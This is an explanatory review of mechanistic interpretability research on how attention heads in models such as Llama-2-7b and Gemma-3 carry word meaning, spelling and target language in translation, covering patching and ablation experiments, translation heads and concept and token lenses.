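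In Llama-2-7b, the patch from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese worked best at about k = 80. Feucht later reported that the model produced the patched word almost 40% of the time at that setting, close to its accuracy at Japanese–Chinese translation. That accuracy is roughly the most the patch could achieve, because supplying a word's meaning is unlikely to help a model that can't normally write the word in Chinese. The 80 heads therefore seem to carry most of the information that determines which word the model writes.

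The patch keeps the five Japanese–Chinese examples, so the model can still infer the task. Patching is therefore better evidence than ablation that the heads carry a word's meaning. It also extends the original ranking, which used only names, to common nouns such as "child".

In the ablation experiment, the gap between translation and nonsense copying was also largest at about 80 heads. This rough agreement between removing the heads' outputs and inserting them is encouraging, although both experiments use the same ranking of heads. Feucht and colleagues intervened at every generated token, so the swapping result does not show whether the model could spell out a long word after receiving its meaning only once.

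### Function vector heads

To translate a word, the model also needs information about which language to write in. Dumas and colleagues suggested that a function vector might supply it. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a vector that represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Adding this vector to a hidden state can make the model perform the task without any examples.

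Suppose the task is to give antonyms, and the examples are "hot → cold" and "big → small". To find the heads that transmit the task, Todd and colleagues average each head's output at the last position over many such prompts. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer show a consistent relation, and insert one head's average output into the shuffled prompt. If this makes the correct antonym of a new word more likely, the head probably carries information about the task:

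function vector score(l, h) = average over tasks and shuffled prompts of [P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, average output of head h inserted) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)]

The highest-scoring heads are called function vector heads, and the sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector. Todd and colleagues used 20 heads in Llama-2-7b. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, adding the vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% over six tasks. In Llama-2-70b, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples.

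Averaging a head's output over prompts about many different words removes most of the information about any particular word, so the average can convey "give the antonym" but not "dirty". The concept copying score instead uses the head's output from a single prompt, which can contain information about a specific word.

### Changing the language and keeping the word

Feucht and colleagues repeated the translation experiment with function vector heads, this time checking whether the model wrote the base prompt's word in the source prompt's output language. When they patched the heads' outputs from French-to-English prompts into German-to-Russian prompts, across 128 pairs, Llama-2-7b tended to write the base prompt's word in English instead of Russian.

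This is the reverse of the effect of patching concept heads, but it did not occur for every set of languages:

| Source prompt → base prompt | Patching concept heads | Patching function vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish–Italian → Japanese–Chinese | Changes the word and keeps Chinese; almost 40% success in Llama-2-7b | Does not switch the output to Italian |
| French–English → German–Russian | Least effective of the three sets | Switches the output to English and keeps the word |
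| Russian–Spanish → English–Japanese | More effective than French–English → German–Russian | Not reported |

The patch failed with Italian, so the only successful switch was to English. The patch may remove the information that the answer should be in Russian without adding that it should be in English. A model trained mostly on English could then default to English. Researchers could test this by mean-ablating the function vector heads in the German–Russian prompt. If the model still answered in English, the French–English prompt would not be responsible for the choice of language.

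Feucht and colleagues point out that concept patching works worst for the languages where function vector patching works best. Perhaps some of the concept heads also carry the output language, so patching them from French–English pushes the answer toward English. The model might then translate the source word correctly but into English, which the test would count as a failure. Counting such answers separately would be useful. The models may also be worse at translating from German to Russian, which would limit how well any patch could do.

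Other work gives mixed evidence on whether function vectors specify a language. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, took function vectors from English and French antonym prompts and added each to the same prompt, which ended with "salty". In Llama-3.1-70B, the English vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The French vector instead raised the probabilities of "su" and "dou", the beginnings of French antonyms, by 31 and 27 points. Since the prompt was the same, the difference in language must have come from the vectors. But Opiełka and colleagues found that French vectors had a negligible effect on the output language in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the size that Feucht and colleagues studied.

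In even smaller models, function vectors seem to carry a general instruction to translate. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from prompts that translate English into French, German or Spanish. Each vector made correct translations rank higher in ten languages, including Arabic and Japanese. In Gemma-2-2B, the intervention raised the probability of the Italian "parola" for "password" more than that of the French or Spanish word. Six to eight of the top ten function vector heads were the same for all the translation directions they compared.

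Laiyk and colleagues used prompts without examples, so nothing else in the prompt indicated which language to write. A word can also rise thousands of places in the ranking and still be an unlikely answer. Even so, these findings make it less certain that the function vector heads in Llama-2-7b carried English from one prompt to the other.

There is clearer evidence for separate heads in a model that answers questions about images. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, asked Qwen3-VL-8B to name a colored shape in English, German, French or Chinese. They patched head outputs from a run with a different image and a different language:

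| Heads patched | Shape changes, language stays | Language changes, shape stays |
|---|---|---|
| 32 heads that read the relevant part of the image | 82.0% | Never |
| 16 heads that set the language | Never | 95.3% |

Patching the same number of random heads produced neither change. Here the concept comes from an image instead of an earlier word, so the 32 heads are not necessarily concept induction heads. Gandikota and colleagues also found the language heads directly by their effect on the answer's language. The function vector score may be a poor way to find such heads because it averages over many tasks unrelated to language. The division may also extend beyond single words, since *Translation Heads* (2026) identifies largely different heads for target language and meaning in whole-sentence translation.

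### Heads with both roles

Some results make it harder to treat concept heads and function vector heads as separate groups. In both Llama models, the highest-scoring concept head also has the highest function vector score by a large margin. In Llama-2-7b, this is head 14.1, the outlier in the concept ranking. The two scores have a weak positive correlation in all four models. The correlation is strongest in the Llama models, where the shared outlier contributes to it.

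Ablation also fails to separate the two kinds of head, because disabling either one lowers accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the tasks needing both kinds. To write "salmon", the model needs information about which word to translate and about the output language, English, so losing either leads to a wrong answer.

The explanation does not account for head 14.1, which ranks first on both scores. This head may have a single mechanism that serves both purposes. Todd and colleagues found that function vector heads in GPT-J mostly attend to the answers in the examples. If a head copied representations of those answers, averaging its output over many prompts would remove most of what is specific to each word and leave what the answers have in common. The average might represent "a capital city" for a task that asks for capitals, or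 "a French word" for translation into French.

On this account, a head could get a high function vector score just by copying words. But if it helped identify the language of the answers, the representations it copied would have to include some information about language. Patching head 14.1 alone between translation prompts would show whether the patch changes the word, the language or both.

Researchers faced a similar problem with token induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that disabling induction heads made models worse at learning tasks from examples. They then repeated the test but left the top 2% of function vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads did little more damage than disabling random heads, which means most of the original effect had come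 from heads that were both induction heads and function vector heads.

The same control would be useful for concept heads. If translation still failed after a researcher disabled only concept heads with low function vector scores, the shared heads could not be the cause. Yin and Steinhardt also ran the reverse control, and performance still fell sharply when they disabled function vector heads but spared the top induction heads. Feucht and colleagues do not report either control for concept heads, so the case for separate roles depends mainly on patching. The patching evidence is stronger for the concept heads, which changed the word without changing the language, than for the function vector heads, which switched the language only to English.

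### Shared between languages or closest to English?

Feucht and colleagues describe concept induction as language-agnostic. Their results support this in that the model can express the copied meaning in a language the source prompt did not use. Saying that the representation is equally close to every language would be a stronger claim. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that models select meaningful words in a space closest to English, even when the input and output are in another language.

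The logit lens converts hidden states from earlier layers into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. With this method, "water" and "lake" appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-70B before it produced "eau" and "lac" in a French sentence about a boat. Grammatical words such as "du" did not go through English first. For Mandarin text, the English equivalent appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma-2-27b, which was trained mainly on English. Shared spelling cannot explain the Mandarin figures, though it might explain some matches for Dutch or French words.

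The logit lens can only describe a hidden state with tokens from the model's vocabulary. A language-neutral representation of a lake would still appear as a word in some language, and English has many more whole-word tokens than most languages. Schut and colleagues therefore also tried to steer the models toward a topic by adding vectors to their hidden states. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing, even though the vectors for a topic were similar across languages. This is better evidence for a bias towards English, though the English vectors might also have worked better because the models represent English text more accurately.

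The averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues does not settle the question. If the representations of "book" in German, Russian and Chinese were all close to the English one, their average would also be close to it, and the model could still translate it.

Evidence for a shared space has the same limitation. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) predicted translation quality by adding one number for the source language to another for the target language. The sum explained 93% of the variation between language pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and 88% in Aya-23-8B, which left little to be explained by mechanisms specific to particular pairs. They conclude that models encode the source text in a shared space and produce the translation from it. But a model that translated through English could show the same pattern, because quality would depend on how well it translated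 the source language into English and English into the target language.

A representation can be shared between languages and still be biased towards some of them. In Gandikota and colleagues' experiment, the combined outputs of the image-reading heads had a cosine similarity of 0.95 when the same image was paired with questions in different languages, compared with 0.50 when the images differed and the language stayed the same. Yet the logit lens always decoded these outputs as English or Chinese words, even when the question was in German or French.

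The concept heads in the Llama models may behave similarly. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that their models' representations are probably biased towards English and may disproportionately reflect perspectives of people in English-speaking regions. Patching from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese can't rule out this bias, because a vector for "child" could be closest to the English word even though neither prompt contains English. A more direct test would compare the heads' outputs for the same word in many languages to see whether the non-English outputs are closer to the English one than to one another. It should include concepts such as "Waldeinsamkeit", for which English has no single word.

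## Separating meaning from target language in whole-sentence translation

Translating a single word may require copying only one meaning. A translated sentence needs many tokens, often in a different order from the original, so separate heads might not handle meaning and language as they do for single words. Théo Lasnier and four colleagues at the French research institute Inria tested this in *Translation Heads*. They divide translation into the subtasks of choosing the target language and writing something equivalent in meaning to the source.

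The experiments covered 20 translation directions, to and from English for each of ten other languages, including French, Chinese, Swahili and Wolof. The models came from the Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama families and had between 270 million and 27 billion parameters.

### Two corrupted prompts

Each clean prompt contains five sentences with their translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. It has no instruction and names no language, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Lasnier and colleagues corrupt the examples in two ways and leave the new sentence unchanged:

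| Corruption | What follows each example sentence | Information the prompt loses |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A correct translation into one of several wrong languages | Which language to write in |
| Meaning | An unrelated sentence in the right language | That the answer should match the source |

They then average a head's output over many clean prompts and insert the average into a corrupted one:

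score(head) = log P(correct next token | corrupted prompt, average clean output inserted) − log P(correct next token | corrupted prompt)

Heads that score high after the first corruption are "language heads", and those that score high after the second are "translation heads". The method closely resembles the function vector score, except that it uses log-probabilities and handles answers many tokens long.

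### Choosing the token position

With a one-word answer, the place to measure is obvious. In a sentence, the corruption may matter at some tokens and not at others. Lasnier and colleagues therefore feed the correct translation to the model token by token, after both the clean and the corrupted prompt, and compare the two sets of predictions at each position i:

D(i) = sum over tokens t of P_clean(t) × log[P_clean(t) / P_corrupted(t)]

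This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. They patch at the position where it is largest.

For example, a model's French translation might begin with "Peu après" ("soon after"). Before the first token, the model might give French openings a total probability of 0.8 and other languages 0.2 on the clean prompt, and the reverse on the language-corrupted prompt (all numbers here are invented). With French and non-French as the only two outcomes, the divergence is 0.83. After "Peu après", the model favors French on both prompts. If it gives the next word a probability of 0.90 on the clean prompt and 0.85 on the corrupted one, the divergence is only about 0.01, so patching there would reveal little about the choice of language.

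Patching before the first token instead identified the same top two language heads in Gemma-3-4B, and in Gemma-3-12B every rule for choosing the position produced similar translations. Smaller models were more sensitive to the choice of position.

### Few heads and a small overlap

In Gemma-3-12B, only 5 to 10 heads (fewer than 1%) had a markedly larger effect than the rest, and they were mostly the same heads in all the translation directions. Smaller models such as Gemma-3-270M had more such heads. Lasnier and colleagues compared the two groups by taking the top 5% of heads of each kind in Gemma-3-12B and computing the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It was 0.13, and it was typically below 0.2 in the other models.

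Since the two sets are the same size, an index of 0.13 means that about 23% of the language heads are also translation heads. Two unrelated sets would share about 5%. The groups are mostly separate but overlap more than chance would predict. The concept and function vector rankings similarly share some of their top heads.

### Translating without an instruction

To test whether these heads are enough to produce a translation, Lasnier and colleagues gave the models a sentence with no examples and no instruction. They added the average outputs of the top language and translation heads to the hidden state at every generated token. With about 1% of the heads from each group, Gemma-3-12B translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction.

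They measured quality with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation (0 to 100, higher is better), and MetricX, which estimates errors (0 to 25, lower is better). From English into the other languages, the steered Gemma-3-12B averaged 34.9 BLEU and 4.7 MetricX. For comparison, these are the scores of ordinary prompts with five examples, averaged over the directions in both ways:

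| Model | BLEU | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.51 | 4.06 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.15 | 4.79 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 24.55 | 7.29 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 12.15 | 13.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.16 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.64 | 8.15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.47 | 10.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.74 | 6.55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.34 | 9.27 |

The steered model is 2.6 BLEU points behind. The real gap is probably smaller, because the steered model's average leaves out translation into English, which is usually easier.

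Steering with only one group of heads gave much lower scores. With translation heads alone, Gemma-3-12B often produced a good translation in Chinese or Spanish instead of the intended French. With language heads alone, it sometimes output only "Vrai" ("true") for a whole sentence. But in three of the five published examples, the language heads alone were enough to produce a proper French translation. This may be because a foreign sentence followed by a signal for French already makes translation a likely continuation.

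### Removing the heads

Lasnier and colleagues also set the heads' outputs to zero while the model followed an explicit instruction to translate. When it translated out of English, removing 1% of the language heads was enough to stop it from reliably writing in the target language. One output switched from French to English mid-sentence: "un homme appelé Aristarchus said that the Solar System moved around the Sun". Removing translation heads lowered quality more gradually. The model repeated the source or omitted parts of it, and in one case it reduced two sentences about the scientific method to a remark that science aims to understand the world around us.

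The pattern reversed in the other direction. Without its language heads, the model still wrote English, though the translations slowly got worse. Removing the translation heads caused a sharp drop in translation quality. Removing random heads did much less damage in both cases.

The persistence of English makes it more likely that Llama-2-7b was also defaulting to English when patching its function vector heads switched the output to that language. The mixed French and English sentence is weaker evidence for this default, because its English half also repeats the source word for word. Every translation direction in the study includes English, so it would be useful to test a pair that doesn't, such as Arabic to Japanese.

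### Why the average output cannot supply a sentence

Despite their similar names, translation heads and concept induction heads are identified by methods that target different things. Lasnier and colleagues average each head's output over prompts about naval blockades, diabetic mice and the solar system, so the average, like a function vector, contains little information about any one sentence. When this average steers a model to translate a sentence about mice, the information about mice must come from the sentence in the prompt, through heads that the experiment does not change.

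The vectors fit this reading. A translation-head vector from one translation direction worked about as well in another, except where Wolof was involved, and vectors from different directions had cosine similarities of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Decoding the top translation head's vector in Gemma-3-12B into tokens gives words such as "Vegetation", "Planting" and "Cryptocurrency", and the list is much the same for several target languages. The top language head's vector in Gemma-3-4B decodes to "French" and "Quebec" when the target is French.

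The selection method would also tend to miss concept heads. The clean and corrupted prompts end with the same sentence, so a head that copies the meaning of "blockade" can do so in both. Replacing its output with an average would remove "blockade", which might even give the head a negative score. Translation heads are therefore best understood as function vector heads for the instruction to match the source's meaning. Their separation from language heads shows that a model represents two parts of the task separately. This differs from the finding of Feucht and colleagues, who separate a word from the language used to express it.

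### Word-level translation heads

Earlier work on single words looks closer to concept copying at first. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, gave Llama-2-7b prompts such as

English: "cloud" - 中文: "

where 中文 means "Chinese". They replaced 中文 with "Nothing" to make a corrupted version, and used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows a change along chosen connections, to find the heads that matter. Fewer than 5% of heads changed the correct token's score by more than 1%. Most were in layers 12 to 20 or the last two layers. Disabling them sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling random heads changed it by no more than about two percentage points.

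Zhang and colleagues sorted the important heads by where they attend. Source heads attend to the word to be translated, indicator heads to the language names and punctuation, and positional heads to neighboring tokens. The source heads are plausible concept heads because they read from the word being translated.

The corruption, however, changes the language name and keeps "cloud", so it favors heads that convey the target language. Lasnier and colleagues confirmed this by applying their own test to Llama-2-7b. Four of the top five heads from the word-level study were language heads, and the most important one, 31.8, had almost no effect in their test. Zhang and colleagues had linked one of the four, 16.26, to the arrival of information about the source word. This head may carry both kinds of information, or the link may exist only because other heads in nearby layers bring in the word. The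 words were also single tokens, so the experiment could not distinguish copying a word from copying a token.

The heads do matter for translation. Training only the 64 most important heads raised Llama-2-7b's Chinese-to-English score from 15.6 to 21.3 BLEU, slightly above the 20.4 from training the whole model. But training changes what a head does, so this gain is weak evidence of what the heads did before training.

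### Heads that align words across languages

Another approach is to look for heads that attend to the source word the model is currently translating. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, found such heads in every model they studied. The heads are few and largely the same across language pairs, and removing them damages translation far more than removing other heads.

A separate language model first labels which source token each output token corresponds to. A head's score is the share of output tokens for which the head attends most to the labeled source token. Olsson and colleagues saw a head whose attention moved back and forth between matching words in three languages, and that head would probably score well.

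According to a summary of *Token Alignment Heads* on the website Paper Notes, Llama-3.1-8B copied the English source verbatim when the researchers disabled its top 30 alignment heads. The dual-route model would predict this if the heads belonged to the meaning route, since the verbatim route would still work. But Lasnier and colleagues saw the same failure when they removed the translation heads they had identified, and in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters they did not find the alignment heads among their translation heads. A model may simply repeat the source when translation fails for any reason.

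The attention of alignment heads is reliable enough to use in a translation system. *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses it to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. The system takes the eight best alignment heads in Gemma-4 E4B for each language pair and accepts a draft word only if the heads' attention peaks on a part of the sentence that the speaker has already said. At a delay of about two seconds, it scored 28.8 BLEU on English-to-German, compared with 22.4 for the baseline. In a diagnostic test, however, only 17% of the heads' attention went to the source text. The peak shows which source word is relevant, but much of the information the heads move may come from elsewhere.

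In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) made a comparison similar to the one between token and concept heads. They hid a fact in a long text and asked about it in the same language or another one. Some heads attend to the same token the model is writing, and others attend to its counterpart in a different language. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two kinds shared between zero and six of their top 15 heads, depending on the language. The cross-language heads were mostly in the middle layers, while many of the same-language heads were in the last three. This matches the layout of concept and token heads, but the overlap is larger among the top 50 heads, about half of which are shared.

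The cross-language heads also seem to do more than carry meaning between languages. Patel and colleagues disabled 25 of them on exam questions written and answered in a single language. In German, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 40.6% to 7.1%, whereas disabling same-language heads lowered it to 34.7%. In Chinese, disabling either kind of head reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount. It is hard to see why German would suffer so much more if the heads only transferred meaning, so some of them may also help keep the output in the right language.

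Of the heads in these studies, alignment heads are the best candidates for concept induction heads because they follow individual words. Attention alone cannot show whether they are concept induction heads, but a first check would be where they attend within a multi-token word. When a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", a concept induction head should attend mainly to "terre", the end of the phrase, rather than to each French token in turn.

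### Swapping the content of a sentence

A direct test would swap content between sentences, using a head's output from a single prompt instead of an average. One prompt could translate "The child drew a book" from German to Italian, and the other "The child drew a lemon" from French to Chinese. Just before each translation names the object, the researcher would record the heads' outputs in the first run and insert them into the second:

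| Inserted output | If translation heads convey only the task | If they also copy content |
|---|---|---|
| Translation heads, averaged over many sentences | "Lemon" in Chinese | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| Translation heads, from the "book" sentence | "Lemon" in Chinese | "Book" in Chinese |
| Concept induction heads, from the "book" sentence | "Book" in Chinese | "Book" in Chinese |

The last row is based on the assumption that concept heads work in sentences as they do in word prompts. The experiment would also test this assumption. Including alignment heads in the experiment would show whether those heads copy the words they attend to. Llama-2-7b is a natural choice of model because researchers have already ranked its concept heads and its translation heads.

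Brinton and colleagues have come close to this experiment. They keep a correct translation r fixed and change the source sentence in the prompt, so that it either matches r or does not. The model's preference for the matching source is

M = log P(r | matching source) − log P(r | different source)

They then estimate how much each head contributes to M through its output at the last position of the prompt. If z is the head's output, the estimate is

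effect(head) ≈ gradient of M with respect to z · [z(matching source) − z(different source)]

The gradient shows how sensitive M is to small changes in z, so there is no need for a separate patched run for every head. Because only the source sentence differs between the prompts, a head with a large effect must carry information about that sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few heads stood out when effects were averaged over 56 translation directions, and their effects were much larger than under control prompts.

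These heads could be concept heads that work on sentences, but the measurement doesn't rule out other explanations. It covers only one position, before the model has generated anything, and the model can attend to the source again at each later token, so the effect may come mostly from the first few words of the translation. A head could also help by conveying the sentence's topic or grammatical form without copying any word. Ranking the same heads by concept copying score and repeating the measurement mid-sentence would help distinguish these explanations.

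## Reading meaning and spelling out of the heads' weights

Patching a head's output shows what the head copied in one prompt. The head's weights are the same for every text, so researchers can use them to estimate what it would copy from any hidden state. Feucht and colleagues combined the weights of the top concept heads into a "concept lens", which extracts a word's meaning from a hidden state. Applying the same method to the token heads gives a token lens, which extracts spelling.

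### From heads to a lens

A head's output is normally an attention-weighted sum over many positions. Feucht derives the concept lens by ignoring the queries and keys and supposing that the head attends to only one position. If that position is "inals", the end of card|inals, its attention weight is 1 and all the others are 0, so only one term remains:

output = OV × x(inals)

This tells us what the head would write if it attended to "inals", whether or not it would do so in a real prompt.

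Feucht then adds up the outputs of the top k heads in the concept copying ranking. If they all read the same hidden state x, adding their outputs gives the same result as adding their matrices first:

OV₁ × x + OV₂ × x + … = (OV₁ + OV₂ + …) × x

The sum in brackets is the lens:

concept lens = sum over the top-k concept heads of OV(l, h)

The token lens is computed the same way, but sums over the top-k token heads. Neither lens needs training, and applying one takes a single matrix multiplication.

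The derivation is exact only for heads in the same layer. In Llama-2-7b, head 13.23 reads the hidden state one layer earlier than head 14.1, but the lens applies both matrices to the same state. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, justify this mainly on the grounds that it works, as adding heads across layers also did in earlier research on function vectors. They suggest it works because hidden states in the intermediate layers are largely interchangeable.

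The formula simplifies in two other ways. It omits the normalization that Llama-2-7b applies to a hidden state before a head reads it. It also assumes that all 80 heads attend fully to the word, although some might hardly attend to it in a real prompt. The lens therefore describes what the heads can extract, and the model may use only part of it.

### Turning the result into words

The lens produces another list of 4,096 numbers. To make it readable, Feucht and colleagues decode it into tokens with the logit lens.

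Their example is "cardinals", which can mean baseball players, Catholic clergy or birds. They applied the concept lens to the hidden state of the token "inals" at every layer of Llama-2-7b, in three prompts. The decoded words related to sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. The spelling is the same each time, so the difference must come from the context.

Feucht (2025) notes that the token lens shows the current token, whereas the logit lens alone shows predictions of the next one. After "the cardinals", for instance, the logit lens alone might give a verb, while the token lens should give "inals", as we would expect from token induction heads.

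The "cardinals" example has a weakness, because the hidden state at "inals" also contains information about the surrounding text. If a prompt mentions the pope, the lens could produce church words from the topic of the sentence, even if the hidden state doesn't encode which sense of "cardinals" is meant. The sentence "The pope watched two cardinals build a nest" would help test this, since bird words at "inals" would suggest that the lens extracts the sense of the word.

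Decoding to single tokens also limits what the lens can show. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that such methods may show only "black" when the hidden state represents "black hole". Their method, which shares the name Concept Lens, scores whole phrases against the hidden state and doesn't use the weights of concept heads.

### Athens − Greece + China

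Vector arithmetic gives a more quantitative test because it compares the lens's outputs directly, without decoding them. In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, which learns one vector for each word, and reported that the vectors for pairs of related words often form parallelograms. For example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is about the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

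Feucht and colleagues tested whether hidden states in Llama-2-7b have this structure. For capital cities, they did the following:

1. Put the same prefix before every city and country, as in "She travelled to Athens" and "She travelled to Greece".
2. Record the hidden state at the last token of each name, at a chosen layer.
3. Multiply each hidden state by a matrix L, such as the concept lens.
4. Calculate L × Athens − L × Greece + L × China.
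5. Check whether L × Beijing is closer to the result than the vector of any other word in the task.

They repeated this for every combination of two pairs and compared four choices of L: no transformation, the concept lens, the token lens, and the sum of the OV matrices of all 1,024 heads. For the lenses they used k = 80, the value that had worked best for swapping concept heads between translation prompts.

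With raw hidden states, the arithmetic was only moderately accurate. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is because a hidden state contains much more than meaning, and the other information interferes. The model may also represent that "Athens" begins with "A", for example, and the differences between first letters do not form a parallelogram. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, using three dimensions instead of 4,096:

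| Word | Which country | Capital or not | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Beijing | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Athens − Greece + China | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The first two numbers of the result match Beijing's, but the spelling number differs, so the result is 5.0 away from Beijing and only 3.2 away from China. The nearest word is "China", which is wrong. If L removes the spelling column, the result matches Beijing exactly.

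The lens changes how much each kind of difference counts when we look for the nearest word. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the arithmetic gives the same answer whether we apply the lens to each word or only to the final sum.

### Meaning and spelling favor different lenses

The concept lens found the right capital in 80% of cases, compared with 47% for raw hidden states. The token lens had a similar advantage when the answer depended on spelling. On the project page for the study, Feucht and colleagues put its accuracy at around 80% for analogies such as code − coding = dance − dancing, compared with around 30% for raw states. The other results mostly follow the same division:

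| Relation | Example | What works best |
|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | Greece, Athens | Concept lens |
| Family members by gender | uncle, aunt | Concept lens |
| Present participle | code, coding | Token lens |
| Plural nouns | cow, cows | Either lens works |
| Verb endings | search, searches | Token lens |
| Adverbs, comparatives and superlatives | big, bigger | Neither lens beats the sum of all heads |

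The two rows that involve adding "s" are the most informative. Either lens works for "cows", which differs from "cow" in meaning as well as spelling, but only the token lens works for "searches", which differs from "search" mostly because of the subject of the sentence. Feucht and colleagues suggest this is because verb agreement has little to do with what a word means.

The sum of all heads is a useful control because it shows that multiplying by OV matrices isn't enough to match the accuracy of a well-chosen lens. But it combines 1,024 heads instead of 80, so it doesn't control for the number of heads. Comparing the two lenses does, and the number of heads doesn't easily explain why each lens is more accurate on different tasks.

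All the versions in the main comparison did better than chance, including the token lens on capitals and the concept lens on spelling. So each group of heads seems to extract some information about both meaning and spelling, in different proportions.

### The comparison with prompting

Feucht and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7b five examples of each relation and asked it to complete a sixth. They describe its score on this test as the best the model can do on a task. On capitals, the concept lens was as accurate as this prompting.

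That overstates what the comparison can show, because prompting and arithmetic choose from different sets of answers. When prompted, the model has to produce "Beijing" out of all the text it could write. In the arithmetic, "Beijing" only has to be closer to the result than the other words in the task. The word2vec currency task covers 30 countries, so it has at most 60 candidate words. An accuracy of 80% on a list of that size does not mean that "Beijing" would be the closest of all the words the model can produce.

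The number of questions can also make the results look more precise than they are. Thirty pairs give 870 ordered combinations, but each country appears in 58 of them, so if the model represents one currency badly, all 58 may fail.

In one respect the test is stricter than the original, because Feucht and colleagues kept the three words in the question as possible answers. Mikolov and colleagues discarded them before choosing the nearest word, so "China" could not have been the answer to the example above.

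The prefix also affects accuracy. Without "You will have to pay in", accuracy on currencies was much lower, possibly because a word such as "real" is not obviously Brazilian money when it stands alone. Leaving out the prefix helped slightly for common capitals and nationalities. The lens can only extract what the model has computed by that position, so an ambiguous word may give a poor result even if the lens works well.

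### Where the arithmetic fails

Feucht and colleagues found it odd that the method did less well on some tasks that look easy, including present participles. The wrong answer was often one of the words in the question. This error is likely when two related words have similar vectors. If "coding" is very close to "code", then coding − code is a short vector, and adding it to "dance" may leave the result closer to "dance" than to "dancing".

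Other failures follow from the geometry. Suppose the vectors had to represent "is the opposite of" as a fixed difference. Since the relation works in both directions, this would require

possible − impossible = impossible − possible

which is true only if the two words have the same vector. Feucht and colleagues therefore did not expect good results on opposites. Their argument is convincing for pairs such as "wish" and "regret", which could come in either order. It is less convincing for "likely" and "unlikely", where the second word always adds a negative prefix. A fixed difference could represent that change, and the token lens might have been expected to find it.

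Relations in which many words share one answer have a similar problem. Both "remember" and "rabbit" begin with R, so a perfect parallelogram would require

R − remember = R − rabbit

and the two words would again have to coincide. They could do so in a space that contained only first letters, but the token heads need to distinguish "remember" from "rabbit" in order to copy them. Feucht and colleagues say that the token lens identifies first letters much more accurately than raw states do, yet they also use this task as an example of a failure that the geometry explains.

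Some relations may be too complex for a single difference to capture. Matching Sequoia National Park to California requires specific knowledge about the park, and there is no general reason why the step from park to state should be the same for every park. Such a failure does not mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the concept heads cannot copy it.

### How many dimensions the lenses use

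The study's title refers to concept and token "subspaces". A subspace is a smaller set of directions within the 4,096-dimensional space of hidden states, like a flat plane in a room. Projecting a vector onto a subspace discards the part of the vector that lies outside it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) explains that a single head can read from and write to only a small subspace because its OV matrix, though large, has a low rank. The rank is the number of independent directions that a matrix preserves. In Llama-2-7b, the rank of each head's OV matrix is at most 128.

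The ranks of 80 such matrices can total up to 80 × 128 = 10,240, more than the 4,096 dimensions available. Their sum can therefore have full rank if the heads use sufficiently different directions, and Feucht and colleagues found that both lenses have full rank. In principle, someone could recover the original hidden state from either lens's output, so the concept lens reduces the influence of the spelling of "Athens" without removing it.

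In the example with invented numbers, multiplying the spelling column by 0.1 instead of deleting it is enough to make Beijing the nearest word. The result is 0.5 away from Beijing and 1.04 away from China.

To find out how many dimensions the arithmetic needs, Feucht and colleagues used singular value decomposition. This method rewrites a matrix as a sum of separate directions, each with a number, its singular value, that measures how strongly the matrix stretches that direction:

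L × x = sum over i of sᵢ × (vᵢ · x) × uᵢ

Here vᵢ is a direction the lens reads from, uᵢ is the direction it writes to, and sᵢ is the singular value. When all but the r largest singular values were set to zero and the arithmetic was repeated at the best layer for each task, accuracy held up with r as low as 256, out of 4,096 dimensions.

This supports the idea that the relevant information occupies a much smaller space, but it doesn't show that the space contains only meaning. Feucht reports that removing the weaker directions did not improve accuracy, though we might have expected it to if those directions mostly carried interference from spelling. Most of the benefit may come from how the lens weights the 256 strongest directions, or the rest may be too weak to affect which word is nearest.

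The small size of the tasks also makes the figure of 256 less striking. Sixty words can differ from one another in at most 59 independent directions, so 256 dimensions leave plenty of room for them. Feucht and colleagues reduced the rank of the all-heads matrix in the same way, so robustness to this change is not specific to concept or token heads. The evidence for a semantic subspace would be stronger if the arithmetic failed when a researcher removed the top 256 directions and kept the other 3,840.

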